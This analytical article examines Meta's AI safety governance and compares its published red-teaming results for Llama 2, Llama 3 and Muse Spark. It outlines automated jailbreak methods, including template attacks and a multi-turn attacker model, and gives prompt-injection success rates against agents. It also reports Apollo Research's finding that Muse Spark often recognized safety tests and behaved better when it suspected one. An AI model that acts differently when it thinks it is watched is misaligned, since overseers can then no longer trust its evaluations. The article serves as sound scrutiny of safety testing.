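Putting alignment staff and red-teamers in the same team, as the combined name suggests, has a possible drawback. If the alignment staff help train a model that the red-teamers attack, the team is partly evaluating its own work. But the red-teamers can get a fault fixed without having to persuade another department.

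According to the June report, two officers, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, were among the "key decision-makers" who oversaw the safety review of Muse Spark, working with legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, its rules for judging catastrophic risk before a release, describes the two officers' roles in more detail. Meta published this version in April 2026, according to *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). An earlier version, the Frontier AI Framework, also provided for a central review involving "senior decision-makers".

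Under the framework, staff first test a model without its safeguards, using automated tests and human evaluation. They also red-team it once it is capable enough in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk then assign the model a risk level, which determines the protections it needs before Meta can consider releasing it. Engineers add the safeguards, and staff assess the remaining risk. The relevant research or product teams review this second assessment, with reviewers from other disciplines when needed. Finally, one of the two officers asks for more tests, requires more safeguards or approves the model.

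The framework is inconsistent about who can give that final approval. Its description of the process allows "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" to approve a model, but its section on accountability requires the Chief AI Officer's approval for deployment and makes that officer the director's supervisor. The most natural reading is that the director can temporarily hold a model back, but only the Chief AI Officer can release it, and that officer could overrule the director.

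The director is responsible for carrying out the risk assessments and producing the preparedness reports. The red-teamers who help write those reports therefore probably answer to the director, though neither the framework nor the June report's governance passage describes the team's managers. Above the director is the Chief AI Officer, a post Zuckerberg created together with MSL, whose job includes getting MSL's models built. A red-teamer's warning reaches the top of the AI organization in few steps, but the person who decides on it also has the strongest interest in a launch. Critics of embedded safety teams raised the same problem in 2023, when it arose at a lower level of the company.

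The framework does provide some checks from outside MSL: a mandatory company-wide risk review for launches, an internal governance function that periodically examines how teams manage risk, and oversight by the board of directors. These could matter a great deal, especially if the launch review can stop a model that the Chief AI Officer wants to release. The framework doesn't specify who runs that review or what happens if its reviewers and the Chief AI Officer disagree. The June report describes the legal, policy, risk and compliance teams as partners in the process, which falls short of giving them a veto.

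An employee who thinks Meta is breaking the framework can complain confidentially or anonymously, and Meta promises protection from retaliation. But under the protocol that Meta was still developing, every complaint goes to the Chief AI Officer and the director as well as to the internal governance function. The Chief AI Officer would therefore receive a red-teamer's complaint that he or she had ignored a finding. Anonymity may not help the red-teamer much if only a few people ran the test.

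Still, the director has more formal power than RAI had, since product teams could decline RAI's advice. The director takes part in setting every frontier model's risk level, and the Chief AI Officer must ensure that the director has enough staff, money and computing power. The process covers only catastrophic risks, namely chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Meta leaves other harms to its "wider AI governance practices", so a tester who found that the assistant treated one group of users worse than another would have to report the problem outside this process.

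The July report on Muse Spark 1.1 gives less detail about who made the decision. Its governance section refers to the framework's "oversight and decision-making processes" without naming either officer, and adds that a small set of outside users had the model before launch. Meta had promised in the framework that these reports would "detail" the internal process behind each release. The lack of detail is more awkward because Meta could not rule out high cybersecurity risk for this model without safeguards, though it had done so for the previous one. The two officers may well have followed the same process as before, but outsiders cannot check this from the section.

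### The Virtue AI hires

In June 2026 Meta hired Bo Li, Dawn Song and Sanmi Koyejo, three co-founders of the AI security startup Virtue AI, along with other members of the startup's team, to add safety expertise. Virtue AI made tools for automated red-teaming and for blocking harmful behavior while a model is running. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* reported from an internal post that Li and Song would report to Friedman, and Koyejo to Rob Fergus, the head of FAIR. Song became vice president of AI research, according to *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, 2026).

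Meta placed Li and Song under the executive it had put in charge of AI products and applied research a year earlier, and Koyejo in a research lab. Neither of their managers was the Director of Alignment and Risk. These placements made sense if their task was to build defenses into AI agents, which Axios gave as the reason for hiring them. But Meta then had red-teaming specialists in at least two places within MSL, under different managers. Only the Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team signed the July report alongside AI Security.

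The arrangement failed within months. *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* (Gold, 2026) reported on 2 October that Meta was letting go of the employees it had hired from the startup. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, attributed this to clashing work styles and said that it "didn't work out as planned". He didn't accuse the employees of poor work, and his explanation is too vague to show whether they had disagreed with Meta about safety or about an ordinary matter such as how to run a project.

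Stone added that MSL remained focused on AI safety, alignment and frontier risk. No source found from October to early December 2026 reports a change to the Preparedness & Red Teaming & Alignment Team. That team had signed its report on Muse Spark Contemplating three weeks before news of the Virtue AI hires, so dismissing those hires probably left Meta's in-house red-teaming much as it was at the start of June.

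## What Meta's published tests show about red-teaming before and after the breakup

The test results that Meta published with its models are better evidence of how its red-teamers worked and what they found than biographies and reporting lines, which can't show either. Three disclosures have enough detail to compare: *Llama 2* (2023), published four months before the breakup; *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), published eight months after it; and Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026.

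| | Llama 2 (July 2023) | Llama 3 (July 2024) | Muse Spark (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tested | Over 350 employees, contractors and outside vendors | A red team of unstated size, plus volunteers in two studies | Meta's own teams and several outside organizations |
| How | People writing prompts by hand | By hand, with some automated conversations | Mostly automated attacks, plus 149 hours of outside testing by hand |
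| Main result | Violating prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 | No significant help to would-be attackers | Attacks broke 44.6% of general harmful requests and 9.0% of cyber requests |
| Left out | Figures for the weapons tests | Names of competing models, number of people in the weapons study | Figures for everyday content safety |

### Llama 2 and Llama 3

The Llama 2 testers included specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, civil rights, law and creative writing. Meta also listed "responsible AI" among their fields, which makes it somewhat more likely that members of RAI took part. Each tester joined a subteam that focused on one kind of risk or attack, wrote prompts, and rated how bad the conversation was on a five-point scale. Meta trained the next version of the model on these conversations, and the testers attacked it again.

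*Llama 2* defines a model's robustness as the average number of prompts per person per hour that draw a violating response, so a lower number is better. On the smallest version of the model, the figure fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds. The average time a tester needed to find a failure therefore rose from about 33 minutes to more than two hours. On average, each new version also resisted 90% of the prompts that had worked on the previous one. Repeated attacks and retraining clearly made the model harder for these testers to break, but part of the drop could have come from testers running short of new ideas.

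The Llama 3 red team was made up of experts in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning, responsible AI and integrity, and content specialists who knew particular languages and markets. That mix fits the backgrounds of the four people who spoke at DEFCON a few weeks later. The team had also begun to automate its tests for some risks, using another language model to converse with Llama 3 and change its approach after each refusal. The team found that long conversations produced more harmful output than single prompts, and that mixing languages weakened Llama 3's safeguards.

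Meta described which kinds of attack worked on Llama 3 but not how often the red team succeeded. It published how often the models gave violating answers on its internal benchmarks, but hid the names of the competing models and acknowledged that outsiders could not reproduce the numbers.

The most informative Llama 3 tests were two uplift studies, which measure whether people do better at a dangerous task with a model than without it. In the cyber study, 62 employees, half of them experienced in offensive security, attempted a simulated hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different one of similar difficulty with the internet and the largest Llama 3 model. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model. Because everyone used the model second, practice should have improved their results, which makes the lack of improvement more convincing, although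 tiredness could have lowered them.

In the weapons study, teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had Llama 3, connected to web search, software tools and hundreds of scientific papers. Experts scored the plans for accuracy, detail and likelihood of success, and the teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly higher. Meta had calculated in advance the sample size it needed, but it didn't publish the number of participants, so readers can't judge how large an effect the study might have missed.

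Meta also tested whether Llama 3 could carry out a ransomware attack by itself in a simulated network. The model found open ports but never broke in. Meta released the code for this test with *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), its fuller account of the cyber tests, so other researchers could repeat it.

Meta concluded in 2024 that Llama 3 added little risk of chemical or biological attack. Two years later, it rated Muse Spark "high risk" in that area before safeguards, and released it only after adding protections it judged sufficient.

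### Muse Spark

The main jailbreak test for Muse Spark used 202 harmful requests in ten areas. Meta's software tried each request in several ways, stopping as soon as one worked. It first sent the request directly, then used publicly known attack templates, then more elaborate disguises. If all of these failed, another language model tried to get Muse Spark to comply in conversations of up to five turns, adjusting its approach after each failure.

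By the end of this sequence, Meta had broken Muse Spark's safeguards on 44.6% of the requests, compared with 31.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 37.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 81.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Muse Spark's rate was close to GPT-5.4's until the final stage, when the multi-turn attacker widened the gap. The comparison is approximate because Meta chose the requests to fit its own content policy and some competitors' built-in filters stayed on during the test.

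The 44.6% is for the bare model. The version of the Meta AI assistant that reasons before it answers did worse, at 52.0%, despite extra filters. Meta traced most of the gap to the system prompt, the standing instructions the product gives the model. Those instructions made the assistant more willing to help with ordinary requests, but sometimes conflicted with the safety rules it had learned in training. The assistant's figure had been 63% before Meta rewrote the prompt ahead of launch.

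This episode is the best evidence in the three disclosures for Meta's argument that safety staff should work close to products. The testers found a fault in the product layer that they would have missed by testing only the bare model, and it was partly fixed before release. But Meta launched an assistant that still failed on more than half of the test requests. It argued that the test assumed direct programmatic access to the model, whereas real users had only a monitored chat window, where automated attacks are much harder.

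Muse Spark did much better on cyber misuse. Meta took 600 prompts asking for help with attacks and tried each one with 22 templates. At least one template worked on 9.0% of the prompts, compared with 31.7% to 59.0% for the three competitors. Meta acknowledged reaching the competitors through business services, which may filter less strictly than their public apps. The templates didn't adapt to the model's replies, so the difference between 9.0% and 44.6% doesn't prove that Muse Spark was safer on cyber requests than on others.

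HandshakeAI, an outside company, attacked successive versions of the system by hand for about 149 hours. Nine of its 58 attempts on the Meta AI assistant succeeded, and Meta agreed that all nine were real failures. After Meta changed the system, the testers retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, rewriting their prompts as they went, and succeeded with two. Rewriting the prompts made this a better check than replaying the old ones, which Meta could have blocked individually.

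Scale AI ran its own jailbreak benchmark and placed Muse Spark behind GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 but ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta's chief AI officer used to run Scale AI, which makes it a less independent tester, but the result was not especially flattering to Meta.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found a higher rate of evaluation awareness in Muse Spark than in any other model it had tested. Muse Spark often recognized that it was in a safety test and reasoned that it should therefore behave well, which affects how to read some of the other results. Meta then compared the model's behavior when its output mentioned that it might be in a test with its behavior otherwise. On a benchmark that checks whether a model declines questions it can't answer, it was right 86% of the time when its output mentioned a possible test and 56% otherwise. Meta found significant differences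 in three alignment tests, but cautioned that other features of the test cases might explain them. It found no sign that awareness had affected its tests of dangerous capabilities.

Fortune (2026) covered the launch of Muse Spark on 8 April, twenty days before the date on the safety report. Meta's staff had the results when they decided to release the model, but it seems the public could not read this version of the report until almost three weeks after the launch.

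### Muse Spark 1.1 and Muse Wonder

In July 2026 Meta reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had failed on one of 202 requests (0.5%) in the same jailbreak test. Comparing this with April's 44.6% overstates the improvement, because Meta had revised the automated judge that decides whether an attack has succeeded. The old judge counted too many harmless answers as failures. Under the new one, the original Muse Spark's failure rate was 25.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 81.7% to 51.0% without any reported change to the model.

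A drop from 25.2% to 0.5% is still very large. Meta attributed it to adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacks made against it. Such training can teach a model to resist the attacks in one test without making it equally resistant to others, so results from outside testers matter more here. On Scale AI's benchmark, the risk score fell from 20.2 to 12.3, a smaller but real gain. The model also refused fewer harmless requests than its predecessor on a separate test, so it had not become safer simply by refusing everything.

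Meta's model remained vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI agent reads while working for a user. In Meta's most realistic coding test, a single injection succeeded 24.2% of the time, and at least one of five succeeded 68.2% of the time. The rates for Claude Opus 4.8 were 1.5% and 8.3%. In April Meta had treated attacks on agents largely as a future concern, because its assistant could do little outside the chat window. By July the company was selling access to a model that developers could connect to their own tools.

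Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) announced the two models on 12 October as the company's most capable to date, built for agents that carry out personal and professional tasks. Pogorelec's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) covered the models' safeguards the next day. Because a description of safeguards does not measure how well they withstand attack, the comparison of test results has to end with Muse Spark 1.1.

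### Why the figures do not form a trend

Llama 2's final figure of 0.45 and Muse Spark's 44.6% have different units, and Meta did not publish enough information to convert one into the other. Comparing them therefore does not show whether Meta's models became easier to break after it dissolved RAI.

Llama 2's figure, 0.45, is the number of failures per hour of human work. Converting it to a success rate requires knowing how many prompts a tester wrote in an hour. At five prompts an hour, 9% would have worked, and at thirty, 1.5% would have.

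Muse Spark's figure counts harmful requests, not hours, and a request counts as broken if any one of a long series of attempts succeeds. Meta's description implies about 70 single-turn attempts per request before the multi-turn attacker began. If each attempt had an independent 0.85% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − 0.0085)^70, or about 45%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the multi-turn attacker supplied some of the successes, but the calculation shows how a model that resists nearly every attempt can still fail on almost half of the requests.

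Tests of Muse Spark 1.1 by Gray Swan, an AI security company, show the same effect. A single prompt-injection attack succeeded 0.3% of the time. When the attacker could try 100 different attacks on each target, at least one succeeded on 23.8% of targets.

HandshakeAI's work is closer to the Llama 2 exercise, since people did the attacking. Its testers succeeded in nine of 58 attempts, which took 1.62 hours each on average. That is roughly 0.1 successes per hour, compared with 0.45 for Llama 2. Even this comparison can't show whether Meta's red-teaming or its models improved, because HandshakeAI counted a series of revised prompts as one attempt, with at most one success, while Meta counted every violating prompt. HandshakeAI's testers also attacked a complete assistant with filters, whereas the Llama 2 figure is for a small model.

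### How the work changed

Meta's disclosures show that red-teaming continued after November 2023 and that some of the same people did it. The April 2026 report credits three of the four DEFCON speakers, Ivan Evtimov, Joanna Bitton and Maya Pavlova, with contributing to the Muse Spark assessment. It also lists Rachad Alao, once RAI's engineering director, among the staff who worked on safeguards.

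Red-teaming also became more automated. In 2023 Meta relied on hundreds of people to think of attacks, while in 2026 software could run dozens of attacks on every request and repeat the tests on a competitor's model. Experienced red-teamers still supplied the strategies that the attacking model used. Automation makes it easy to test each new version, but it steers testing toward harms that a software judge can recognize.

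Meta's later reports gave far more space to catastrophic risks. Meta covered its weapons tests of Llama 2 in one sentence, ran two studies with human participants for Llama 3, and organized much of the Muse Spark report around chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The reorganization may not have caused this shift, since newer models can do more dangerous things, and OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing similar assessments, from which Meta took some of its comparison figures.

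The published tests don't show whether Meta had more or fewer red-teamers after the breakup. The 350 people who tested Llama 2 were not a standing team, and Meta gave no headcount for the Llama 3 red team. The Muse Spark report names more than 100 contributors, but they include policy staff and specialists in other fields. It credits six core contributors with the work on adversarial robustness, but these credits are not a staff count.

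The documents are also poor evidence of whether the red-teamers could delay a launch. Meta added safeguards after the "high risk" finding and rewrote the system prompt, but the people in charge of the release evidently agreed to both changes. A test of the red-teamers' authority would need a case where those people disagreed. None of these results can show what RAI would have done if Meta had kept it. It might have insisted on more fairness testing, or it might have kept writing advice that product teams ignored.

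### Fairness and transparency after Llama 2

RAI's main subject, fairness, is harder to find in the later documents. For Llama 2, Meta measured how much toxic language the model produced about different groups and whether the tone of its writing changed with race, religion or gender. The method was crude, since an even tone doesn't guarantee equally good answers, and *Llama 2* acknowledged that products might need tests on more groups and in the setting where people would use them. But Meta published the results by group in an appendix, so readers could see how the model wrote about each one.

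Neither Muse Spark report has a section on fairness or bias. The closest equivalent in April was an exploratory study of how well the model reflected different cultural values. Meta also repeated its cyber-misuse tests in seven other languages and found similar refusal rates, but those tests measure whether safeguards hold, not whether speakers of those languages get equally useful help. Llama 3's earlier safety filter also left out unequal treatment by the model. Its 13 main hazard categories included hate and defamation, but none covered serving one group worse than another.

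Meta also disclosed less about everyday harms. For Llama 2, it published the share of violating answers for each broad type of risk, including bad medical or legal advice. For Muse Spark, it tested dozens of categories, with additional standards for users under 18, but reported only that the assistant had met Meta's internal requirements. It didn't publish the violation rates or the thresholds, so outsiders cannot check that conclusion against the results. The July report has no content-safety section.

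The April report did cover privacy, another part of RAI's work. Meta gave the model invented user profiles and checked whether it revealed personal details in tasks where they didn't belong. It disclosed 78.3% of the details at least once over repeated trials, compared with 5.1% for GPT-5.4. Meta said its assistant could not yet send such information to third parties. The July report has no section on this test, although Meta was by then releasing the model for use in agents.

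Meta promised in April that its new reports would explain where its evaluations had fallen short, and it partly kept that promise. It published the assistant's 52.0% failure rate and Apollo's criticism, and in July it described a bug that had led models to recognize one of its tests. The 2026 reports are more open about catastrophic risks and jailbreaks than anything Meta published about Llama 2.

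A safety report on a language model wouldn't normally cover RAI's other work, such as system cards and fairness tests on ranking and advertising systems, and Meta may have continued that work elsewhere. The gap in the Muse Spark reports is therefore evidence of how Meta presents its language models, but only weak evidence that RAI's older work stopped.
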